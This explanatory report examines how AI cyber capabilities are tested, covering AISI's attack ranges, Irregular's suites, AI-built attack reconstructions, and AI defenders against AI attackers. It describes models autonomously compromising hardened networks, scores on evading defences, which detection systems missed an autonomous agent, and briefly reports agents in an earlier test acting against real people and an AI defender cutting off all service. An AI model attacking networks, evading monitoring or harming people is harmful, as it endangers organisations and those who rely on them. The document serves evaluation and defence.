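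The researchers built five agents of increasing complexity. The first had a simple prompt and the second a carefully written one. The third could also search a store of documents. The fourth had the most relevant material directly in its instructions. The fifth revised the fourth's plan with advice from a "wargamer", a tool that looks for weaknesses by predicting the enemy's responses. Each agent ran on three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528. The researchers ran each combination three times and kept the most comprehensive and coherent plan, which reduced 45 plans to 15.

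Three people who had led their countries' Locked Shields teams scored each plan from 1 to 10. They also answered yes, partially or no to whether a team could carry out the plan, whether its priorities were reasonable, and whether its resources were reasonable. The researchers separately compared the AI plans with the human teams' after-action reports.

The fourth agent scored highest, with 7 out of 10 for the plan and 80% for whether a team could carry it out. It ran on GPT-5 and received full marks for its priorities. All the other agents listed systems that didn't exist or left out some they were supposed to defend. The fifth agent started from the best plan but made it worse. It focused on technical details, some of them made up, and no longer listed every system. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suspect that it had too much material to keep track of.

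The agents were bad at staffing. Their teams were on average 85% smaller than the human ones, which the researchers attribute partly to old training data, because Locked Shields teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years. The agents may have been right to choose smaller teams, since the high-performing human teams were 23% smaller than average, but a leader who followed them would have had far fewer people than even those teams. More than 93% of the agents' teams also had a flat structure, while over 81% of the human teams had a layer of operations leaders between the commander and the squads.

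Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can significantly accelerate planning, with people checking the output. This is plausible, but they report no planning times for either the agents or the teams. The score of 7 out of 10 is also hard to interpret because the judges didn't score the human plans, which might have done better or worse. The researchers didn't have those plans and had to infer the main decisions from the after-action reports.

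Picking the best of three answers also made the agents look better than they were, because their output varied a lot from run to run. A real team would need someone experienced enough to make the same choice. No one used an AI plan to defend a network, so the judges rated how sensible the plans looked. Sarjakivi has led a winning Finnish team and is also director of strategy at the security company DNV Cyber. Newer models would probably write better plans, but they wouldn't fix these problems with the comparison.

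### Separating the AI from the team

Live exercises do offer real defenders who are short of time. They face a flood of alerts while someone demands a press statement, and a hasty decision can take down the service they are protecting. An AI tool that sorts alerts well in a laboratory may be useless in these conditions because nobody has time to read its output. Felix Schallock, who led the technical work on SANS's grid, saw some teams arrive with their own tools for inspecting industrial traffic, while others had to adapt during the exercise because defenders are limited in what they can do to a running power plant.

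Locked Shields packs its attacks into two days, after a week of preparation, so it gives little practice in noticing an intruder who prepares for months. According to a NATO official cited in InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), the attackers who hit Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025 had started preparing about nine months earlier. The same article describes a newer NATO exercise, Cyber Coalition 26, in which participants defended the digital systems of their own countries rather than those of an invented state. That should make the network more realistic, though not the timescale.

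A more basic weakness of the exercises as evidence about AI is that each one happens once and teams choose their own tools. If the teams with the best AI win, the cause may be their skill and funding, since skilled, well-funded teams also tend to buy or build good AI. Singapore was in one of the three highest-scoring teams in 2025 and in the winning team in 2026, with different partners. That could be chance, or it could reflect skill unrelated to language models.

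Comparing one year with the next doesn't help much. In 2025 the organisers introduced a new scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). In 2026 they added the election system and the larger grid. Schallock also thinks players improve every year, so scores might rise without any contribution from AI.

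Organisers could draw lots and give AI to eight of the 16 teams. Suppose team scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be

10 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 5 points.

The organisers would then need to see an apparent gain from AI of about 11 points to be reasonably confident that it wasn't luck. They would usually miss a useful gain of five points.

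Comparing each team with itself would be better. Every team would work with AI on one day and without it on the other, and half of them, chosen at random, would start with AI. SANS's overnight reset suggests that this is technically possible. If the change in a team's score between the two days has a standard deviation of 4 points for reasons unrelated to AI, the standard error falls to 4/√16, or 1 point, and an effect of a little over 2 points becomes detectable. However, a team that starts with AI might remember on the second day what it learned from the AI on the first. Because the teams share a grid, a team could also lose points when its neighbour's generator fails. For the test, the organisers would have to disconnect the teams' grids from each other or leave those points out.

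They would also need to record more than scores. For each team, they should note the AI model and version, what the AI could see and do, how much computing it used, and the team's size, experience and earlier results. For each incident, they need the time the attack began, the time of the first alert, what the AI proposed, whether a person accepted, changed or rejected it, and when the action took effect. With these times they could work out whether the AI sped up detection, the decision or containment. They should count outages that defenders caused themselves separately from those caused by the red team.

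A good defensive tool can also look useless if the red team uses better models against some blue teams than others, or switches models overnight. The simplest solution is to keep the red team's tools the same throughout both days and log which attacks a model helped with.

Much of this material may already exist. Pihelgas notes that exercise data captures realistic decisions by defenders and can support research for months afterwards. Getting countries to agree to the experiment would be harder. They send teams to Locked Shields to train and compete, and few would want to give up their AI for a day or reveal exactly what it can do. The Partners' Run seems a better place to start. It has as many teams and a similar network, and many of its participants come from universities and companies that might be glad to publish the result.

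## Automated tests of AI attackers on simulated networks

Automated tests allow the controlled comparison that Locked Shields lacks. Evaluators can compare two models by giving ten copies of each the same network, goal and tools. However, these tests usually have no one defending the network.

### How a run works

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model's goal on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model works from a computer inside the range running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common security-testing tools.

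A language model only produces text, so evaluators use a program called a scaffold to run its commands. AISI used a simple one for The Last Ones. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses older parts of the record along the way.

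If evaluators don't fully reset the range between runs, what one attack leaves behind could spoil the next result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US policy institute RAND, reports that one model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. A later attacker could benefit in the same way if a company doesn't fully clean up after an intrusion.

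Evaluators also need to know what the model did, and its own account can be wrong. *The Offensive Frontier*, from the US consultancy Booz Allen, describes a scoring system that uses only network traffic and the logs of the attacked machines.

Testers can score an attack by how far it got or by whether it succeeded. On The Last Ones, AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and also counts full solves. The two scores can give very different impressions. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

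The three solved attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6. The main difference was that in three attempts it got past whatever stopped it in the others and completed every remaining step.

A full solve matters most to someone who wants to know whether the attacker can reach the database. The number of steps completed also matters to a defender, because an intruder who is 18 steps in may already hold several machines. But steps differ in difficulty, so the step count can overstate a model's progress, for example when it completes 15 easy steps and always gets stuck on the sixteenth.

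### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is the easiest of the three AISI ranges described here. The network is small and weakly defended, AISI planted a route through it, and the attacker starts inside. Before April 2026 no model had finished it. Later that spring, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that capabilities can jump without a new model release. A bank that relied on the April result for Mythos Preview would therefore soon have had outdated information, even though the model's name had not changed.

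Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because the model got stuck in the IT part of the network. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the newer Mythos Preview completed it less often than the 32-step The Last Ones. If all steps in a chain were equally hard and independent, the model's 60% success rate on The Last Ones would imply about a 98% chance of success at each step, and its 30% rate on Cooling Tower about 84%. A typical step on Cooling Tower was therefore much harder for the model, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

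### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next range, Zero Energy, and expected it to last. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI tested one of them, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November.

The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks for corporate work, management, and research and development. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine has endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity and can block it. The models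 started with network access but no login. To succeed, they had to obtain the credentials of the research network's main administrator. AISI gave them this goal and no hints.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the builders planted no attack route, so the models had to find weaknesses that the builders didn't know about. AISI therefore had no guarantee that a way through existed, and a failure by every model would have been hard to interpret.

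GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

Both successful models did original security research. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. Defending a network against every known technique may therefore not protect it from an attacker that can work out new ones.

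In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an explainer from the news site Thesis9, also objects to coverage that compared these five hours with AISI's five months, because the model was attacking a network and AISI was building one.

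The water utility with the four-and-a-half-hour response would have had time to respond to even the fastest run if its staff had received a useful alert within about the first 48 minutes. The Zero Energy test can't show whether they would have, because the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access while someone tried to remove them, or do real damage.

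AISI also misconfigured a router on the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still had no login, but AISI says that in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from the internet. The results are still relevant because real networks have misconfigurations too, and this one went unnoticed even though experts had reviewed the range. In the next version, AISI will test the two starting points separately.

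AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing a model this way is still useful because safeguards can fail, and because AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The NCSC responded to the result by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on how such models change the risk for all organisations.

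### How much ten attempts can show

A model that solves a range in 6 of 10 attempts might succeed 60% of the time in the long run, or it might have been lucky. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

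For 6 of 10, p is 0.6 and n is 10, and the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

| Range | Model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
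| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones overlap a lot, but overlap doesn't prove that the models are equally good, so the difference needs a direct test. Together, the two models succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If those successes had been distributed at random, the models would have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. This result alone is therefore weak evidence for ranking one model above the other.

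The same calculation applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6 out of 10. Only the newer version solved Cooling Tower, which is some further evidence of improvement.

Evaluators would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 60% from one of 30%. At $85 an attempt, AISI's figure for two older Anthropic models, that would cost about $3,400 per model. This is a small sum for a government institute or an AI lab, although the attempts also take computing capacity and staff time.

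The difference between the OpenAI models on Zero Energy is much clearer. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's would be 1 in 455, even if Sol had made only three attempts to Astra's 12. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every completed run, so success rates can no longer separate them, though speed and cost still do.

It is also uncertain how well the model would do on other networks, and more attempts on this one would not settle that. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came on the same range, Zero Energy, with the same router fault. The interval of 76–100% therefore describes how reliably the model can solve that range, not how likely it would be to succeed on a hospital's different network. To estimate that likelihood, evaluators would need to test the model on many different networks, and AISI took five months to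 build this one.

### Time horizons

AISI has too few ranges to draw a trend from them, so it measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short, separate tasks. In each one, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from autumn 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes, though the model itself may take more or less time than a human.

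In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's set contains six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than half a year after releasing Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, which would explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a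 one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It has since raised its forecasts repeatedly and, according to Thesis9, sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

The estimate of 4.7 months rests on few data points. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The estimate also draws on few models, although it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

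Other researchers have reached similar figures with different tasks. According to AISI, results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* estimates about five months from five sets of hacking and command-line tasks, some of which take a person less than a minute. The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend is an accident of the tasks it chose, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three share, such as the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. AISI says that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

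AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. Without that cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, the tasks are no longer long enough to show where the newest models would start to fail, since the longest takes a human 12 hours. The time horizon is useful for showing how fast models improved up to early 2026, but it is a poor measure of how capable the best ones are now.

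### Irregular's test suites

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI labs, uses different tests from AISI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for which the company worked with OpenAI, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three test suites.

The Atomic Challenges are narrow tasks that each test a single skill. Irregular reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best models' success rate on the hard ones was near zero until mid-2025 and rose to roughly 60% by late that year, which it attributed to better scaffolds as well as better models. At that time Irregular still thought that models could not carry out intrusions on their own, because they lost track of the network, drifted from the goal and failed to recover from dead ends. It warned against assuming that these limits would last, and Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones the following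 spring.

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can combine such skills in a multi-stage attack. Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order them, choose between branches or fix their own errors. Each scenario has an "attack tree", a diagram of what the attacker must achieve before each further step becomes possible, so evaluators can see where an attack failed even if the model took an unusual route. Irregular has also extended its difficulty scores from single tasks to whole operations in *Introducing SOLVE+*, because an operation can take an expert weeks or months.

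FrontierCyber has the most realistic targets because it uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
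| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and they evidently did not match what was difficult for the models. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has reached a particular "level".

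GPT-6 Astra also discovered several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, including one in a widely used database system. This is stronger evidence of danger than a success on an invented network, because the software is in use. The model found another flaw in a browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so that flaw would not be enough by itself to take over an ordinary browser.

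GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The average is a better guide to the risk on a monitored network, where failed attempts can alert the defenders.

The most interesting result for defenders is that evasion scores barely changed. Irregular published only the overall scores, so outsiders can't tell which defences the models had to evade. But if the result holds more generally, models have recently improved most at the parts of an attack that an undefended range tests, and least at evasion, which it doesn't test.

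Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI saw the same model solve Zero Energy, which AISI called hardened, in every completed run. Both findings can be right because the reports apply "hardened" to different kinds of target. An attacker on Zero Energy can exploit the way many machines and accounts depend on each other, while a FrontierCyber challenge may require finding a new flaw in a single well-protected product. AISI also tested later and used its own scaffold and budget.

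Irregular keeps its test environments private so that the answers don't end up in models' training data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take the difficulty and realism of the tests largely on trust.

### Why scores can be too low

A test's token budget limits how much effort a model can put into an attack. This mattered little with older models, which soon got stuck and wasted extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project by AISI and Irregular, found that models released from November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million.

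AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points. Further gains therefore soon require very large budgets, but a low score from a test with a small budget is also weak evidence of safety. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

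An attacker would care about the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeds 1% of the time with a $5 budget, 10% with $20 and 16% with $80, each success costs an average of $500, $200 and $500 respectively, so the attacker would do best to stop each attempt at $20 and start again. In AISI and Irregular's data, the cost per success also fell and then rose as budgets grew, and they recommend that evaluators use it to choose a budget. But the budget with the lowest cost per success doesn't show the most a model can do, and a state that badly wants to get into a particular ministry may be willing to pay more.

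AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for several reasons. It thought that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It also kept internet access off throughout, so the models could not look up documentation or download tools, as a criminal's model could. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people.

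### Why scores can be too high

The results are a lower bound only for networks like Zero Energy. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them. A Windows feature that protects login credentials didn't work well on the simulated machines, so AISI turned it off. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A real company with newer updates and that feature switched on might have been harder to attack.

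Other simplifications could have made the models' task either easier or harder. A small network gives an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate, so there was little to confuse the models, but they also had no employees to trick or forgotten servers to attack.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays a broader argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected disaster as soon as a model reached a certain score. It is weaker evidence about what the model could do, because criminals also need a motive, a target and a way past the safeguards, and victims may not discover an intrusion until months later.

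The lack of defenders is probably the main reason scores could be too high. Suppose that a model completes The Last Ones 60% of the time without defenders, and that a security team would have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would go unnoticed 19% of the time (0.95³²), so the model's overall success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. If the team's chance were only 1% at each step, the success rate would still be about 43%. A model that knew about the defenders might also work more quietly, which would lower their chance of noticing it but could slow it down. AISI's tests measure the success rate without defenders, but estimating the chance of detection at each step requires putting defenders on the range.

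## Testing defences and response plans against AI attackers

Testers measure a security control's effect by running the same attack with and without it. AISI's scores from undefended ranges cover only the case without controls. Researchers have also begun running tests with controls in place, using AI to attack, defend, or both.

### The same attack with a control on and off

Testers restore the range to the same state before every run. They give the attacker the same starting point, goal, tools and token budget, and change only the security control being tested. Then they compare how often the attack succeeds, how long defenders take to detect it and to contain it, and how much normal work stops.

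When the attacker is a model, one run with a control on and one with it off aren't enough. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs with the control off and in 2 of 10 with it on. If the control had no effect and the eight successes fell at random among the 20 runs, two or fewer would land in the "on" group about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence for buying an expensive control. With twice as many runs and the same success rates (12 of 20 and 4 of 20), the figure drops to about 1%. The testers should also randomise the order of the runs, because otherwise a fault that appears on the range halfway through could look like an effect of the control.

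Average detection times can mislead because they leave out the attacks that defenders miss. Suppose defenders detect 4 of 10 attacks without the control being tested, each after 20 minutes. With the control, they detect the same four just as quickly, plus five more after 50 minutes each. The average detection time rises from 20 minutes to about 37, although the defence is better. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of all attacks detected within an hour, which here rises from 40% to 90%.

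To measure how much a defence disrupts normal work, testers also need runs with no attacker. Simulated staff do their usual work with the defence on and then off, and the testers count the tasks that fail. If every run includes an attack, they can't separate the damage done by the attacker from that done by the defence.

After defenders add a firewall rule, testers should replay a recording of the original attack and also run the attack with a live model, which can look for a way round the rule. The replay shows whether the defenders closed the original route, and the live run shows whether the model can find a similar one.

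### Rebuilding known attacks on a model water plant

After a serious intrusion, other organisations usually receive a written description. Somebody has to turn that description back into a working attack before they can test their own defences against it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), a system the laboratory's researchers built around Anthropic's Claude to do this.

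A defender describes the attack in ordinary English. ALOHA works out the steps and links them into a chain with the help of Caldera, MITRE's free software for imitating known attackers. It then launches the rebuilt attack against the target system in an isolated environment, where the defenders have already installed new protections. If the attack gets through, they strengthen the protections and ALOHA attacks again. When a step fails because of an error, ALOHA writes its own fix, whereas previously a person had to fix errors on almost every run.

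The researchers tried this on a model water treatment plant that the laboratory operates for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the test took place in summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which has long been behind the company's best models.

The published accounts differ on which task took three hours instead of weeks. PNNL describes the task as defending against the attack. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an interview with the researchers, describes it as completing the attack sequences. Anthropic describes it as reconstructing the attack, and attributes the three-hour estimate to PNNL. Anthropic's version is probably right, because reconstruction is the task that PNNL expects to take weeks by other means. None of the accounts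 mentions a team that rebuilt the same attack by hand for comparison, so the "weeks" figure comes from the researchers' knowledge of how long such work normally takes.

They have some grounds for the estimate. Kristopher Willis, one of the developers, told SIGNAL Media that a few years ago a person took 20 to 30 days to rebuild and check the techniques in a leaked 30-to-40-page manual from the group behind the Conti ransomware. He said ALOHA does this in about an hour. Some companies charge tens of thousands of dollars for such work. Even if ALOHA takes ten times as long as Willis said, the saving is large.

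But ALOHA saves time in only one stage of the loop, rebuilding the attack. People still choose which incident to study, describe it, decide what to change and make the change. Suppose a utility used to spend three weeks rebuilding an attack and six weeks getting a new pump-controller setting approved and installed. With ALOHA, the total would fall from nine weeks to a little over six. The utility would gain more from ALOHA by testing several candidate settings before seeking approval.

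When a tool the researchers had prepared for bypassing a Windows security feature failed in one run, Claude switched to a different known technique without being told to. This helps find gaps, but it complicates before-and-after tests. If an attack succeeds after the defenders have changed something, they need to know whether their change failed or Claude did something new. They could save the exact attack chain from the first run and replay it, and let Claude improvise only in separate runs.

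ALOHA is good evidence that an AI model can make tests of a plant's defences much easier to prepare, but how much safer the test plant became is unknown. Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic has reported how often the attack succeeded before and after the defenders changed the plant's protections, or whether any change interrupted water treatment.

The division of labour shows what a joint simulation can offer. Anthropic supplied the model, and the laboratory supplied the expertise and a physical plant that an AI company would be unlikely to own. According to Anthropic, neither could have done the work alone. Making attacks cheaper to reconstruct might also encourage defenders to share their reconstructions. PNNL points out that a company that has paid a great deal to rebuild an attack has little incentive to give the result to others who might face it. The researchers hope to release ALOHA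 as open-source software, although Willis was cautious about whether they would get permission. They next want to use it to test whether patched software is still vulnerable to the attack that the patch should stop.

### AISI attacks its own cloud platform

AISI has used AI models against a copy of its own system as well as against the model water plant. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project on the staging version of the institute's research platform, a separate copy where engineers try out changes before they go live. The staging version held no real data but had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform.

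The team assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. It tried three methods. In the simplest, a commercial coding agent reviewed the source code. In the second, a model probed the running system on its own. In the third, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action before it ran.

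The code review took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical". It also took the most human time, because many of the flaws were less serious than the model had indicated, or the team had already dealt with them elsewhere in the code.

Both of the other methods uncovered the same misconfiguration. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. This attack cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole project, across several models, used less than £1,000. The team has since fixed the flaw.

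The exercise also tested two detection systems. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine. It flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on credentials and unexpected network traffic. An organisation with only the basic system would have had no alert to respond to, even if it had a good response plan.

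AISI does not report when the advanced system raised its alerts, or whether it did so before the model reached the data. If the alerts came during early, clumsy attempts, a security team might have stopped the attack at step two, but if they came after the model reached the data, the team could only have investigated. AISI could find out by restoring the old misconfiguration on an isolated copy and replaying the five steps against each detection system.

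### The UK government's trial

The UK has applied a similar approach to published code from across central government. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, ran weekly hackathons in which teams from nine public organisations used AI models to search the code for weaknesses. AISI and NCSC specialists took part. In a month, participants recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, according to the centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

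That is about £32 a finding, excluding staff costs. If an engineer took two hours to check each finding, at an assumed £50 an hour, the checking would cost about £41,000, or three times as much as the tokens. Some of the 407 findings were also weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered with other controls.

Other weaknesses were serious, including one that would have let an outsider run their own code on the system that automatically tests and prepares changes for a key government digital service, and possibly steal the secrets stored there. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

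The organisers let each team build its own tools. One team passed the code through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's severity after noticing a backup mechanism. Another team ran conventional scanners, then had a model connect their results into possible attack paths. A third team turned lessons from an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Claude.

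The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the structure around the model mattered more than the choice of model. This fits AISI's research, but the hackathons are weak evidence for it, because the teams differed in their code, staff and methods, and nobody ran the same code through two models in the same structure, or through one model in two structures. The hackathons are better evidence that models produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. Repairs add a further delay, because every confirmed flaw still has to go through a department's normal process for changing software.

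The trial has since grown into Project Dromos. Chapman (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, that two pilots had covered 548 code repositories and produced 1,352 findings across 18 departments. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work. It has not published a breakdown of the findings by severity or department, so the total can't show how exposed the departments were.

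A count of flaws also doesn't show whether a security team would notice somebody exploiting them. To test this, a department would need to put a copy of the service on a range and have a model attack it twice, once when it was running the old code and once when it was running the repaired code, while the department's staff watched the alerts.

### AI defenders against an AI attacker

AI models can also act as defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI attacker alone on several networks, then repeated the attack with AI defenders present. The researchers are mainly from Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, which supplies ranges for military and government exercises, so both companies have a commercial interest in the results.

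Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended runs. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that organisations can run on their own computers. The attacker was told only where to start. On the larger ranges, the defender had a 30-minute head start, the network plans, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring systems.

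The researchers tried three arrangements on two simple networks, with 60 minutes per run: a defender on one important machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender controlling all of them. A "flag" in these runs is a hidden string that the attacker captures to prove it got in. On the two larger ranges, which modelled a technology company and a pair of public bodies, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

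| Network | Defender | Attacker's haul | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | On one machine | 4 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | Covering all machines | 0 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 18 to 21 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | Covering all machines | 0 flags | 1 hour |
| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 11 min |
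| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 45 min |
| Two public bodies | None | 16 machines | About 48 h in five sessions |
| Two public bodies | Opus 4.6 | 0 machines | 6 h 53 min |
| Two public bodies | alias2-mini | 0 machines | 4 h 39 min |

The perfect scores on the simple networks are less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked incoming traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, which kept the attacker out but would also have kept out customers and staff. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not measure such disruption.

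Defending one machine achieved little on the larger of these networks, because the attacker could use nine others with the same weakness. With no defender, the attacker captured 20 of the 30 flags. The best-placed defender reduced that to 18, and in one defended run the attacker captured 21. The researchers credit these defenders with protecting 30% to 40% of the flags, but the attacker missed about 33% with no defender.

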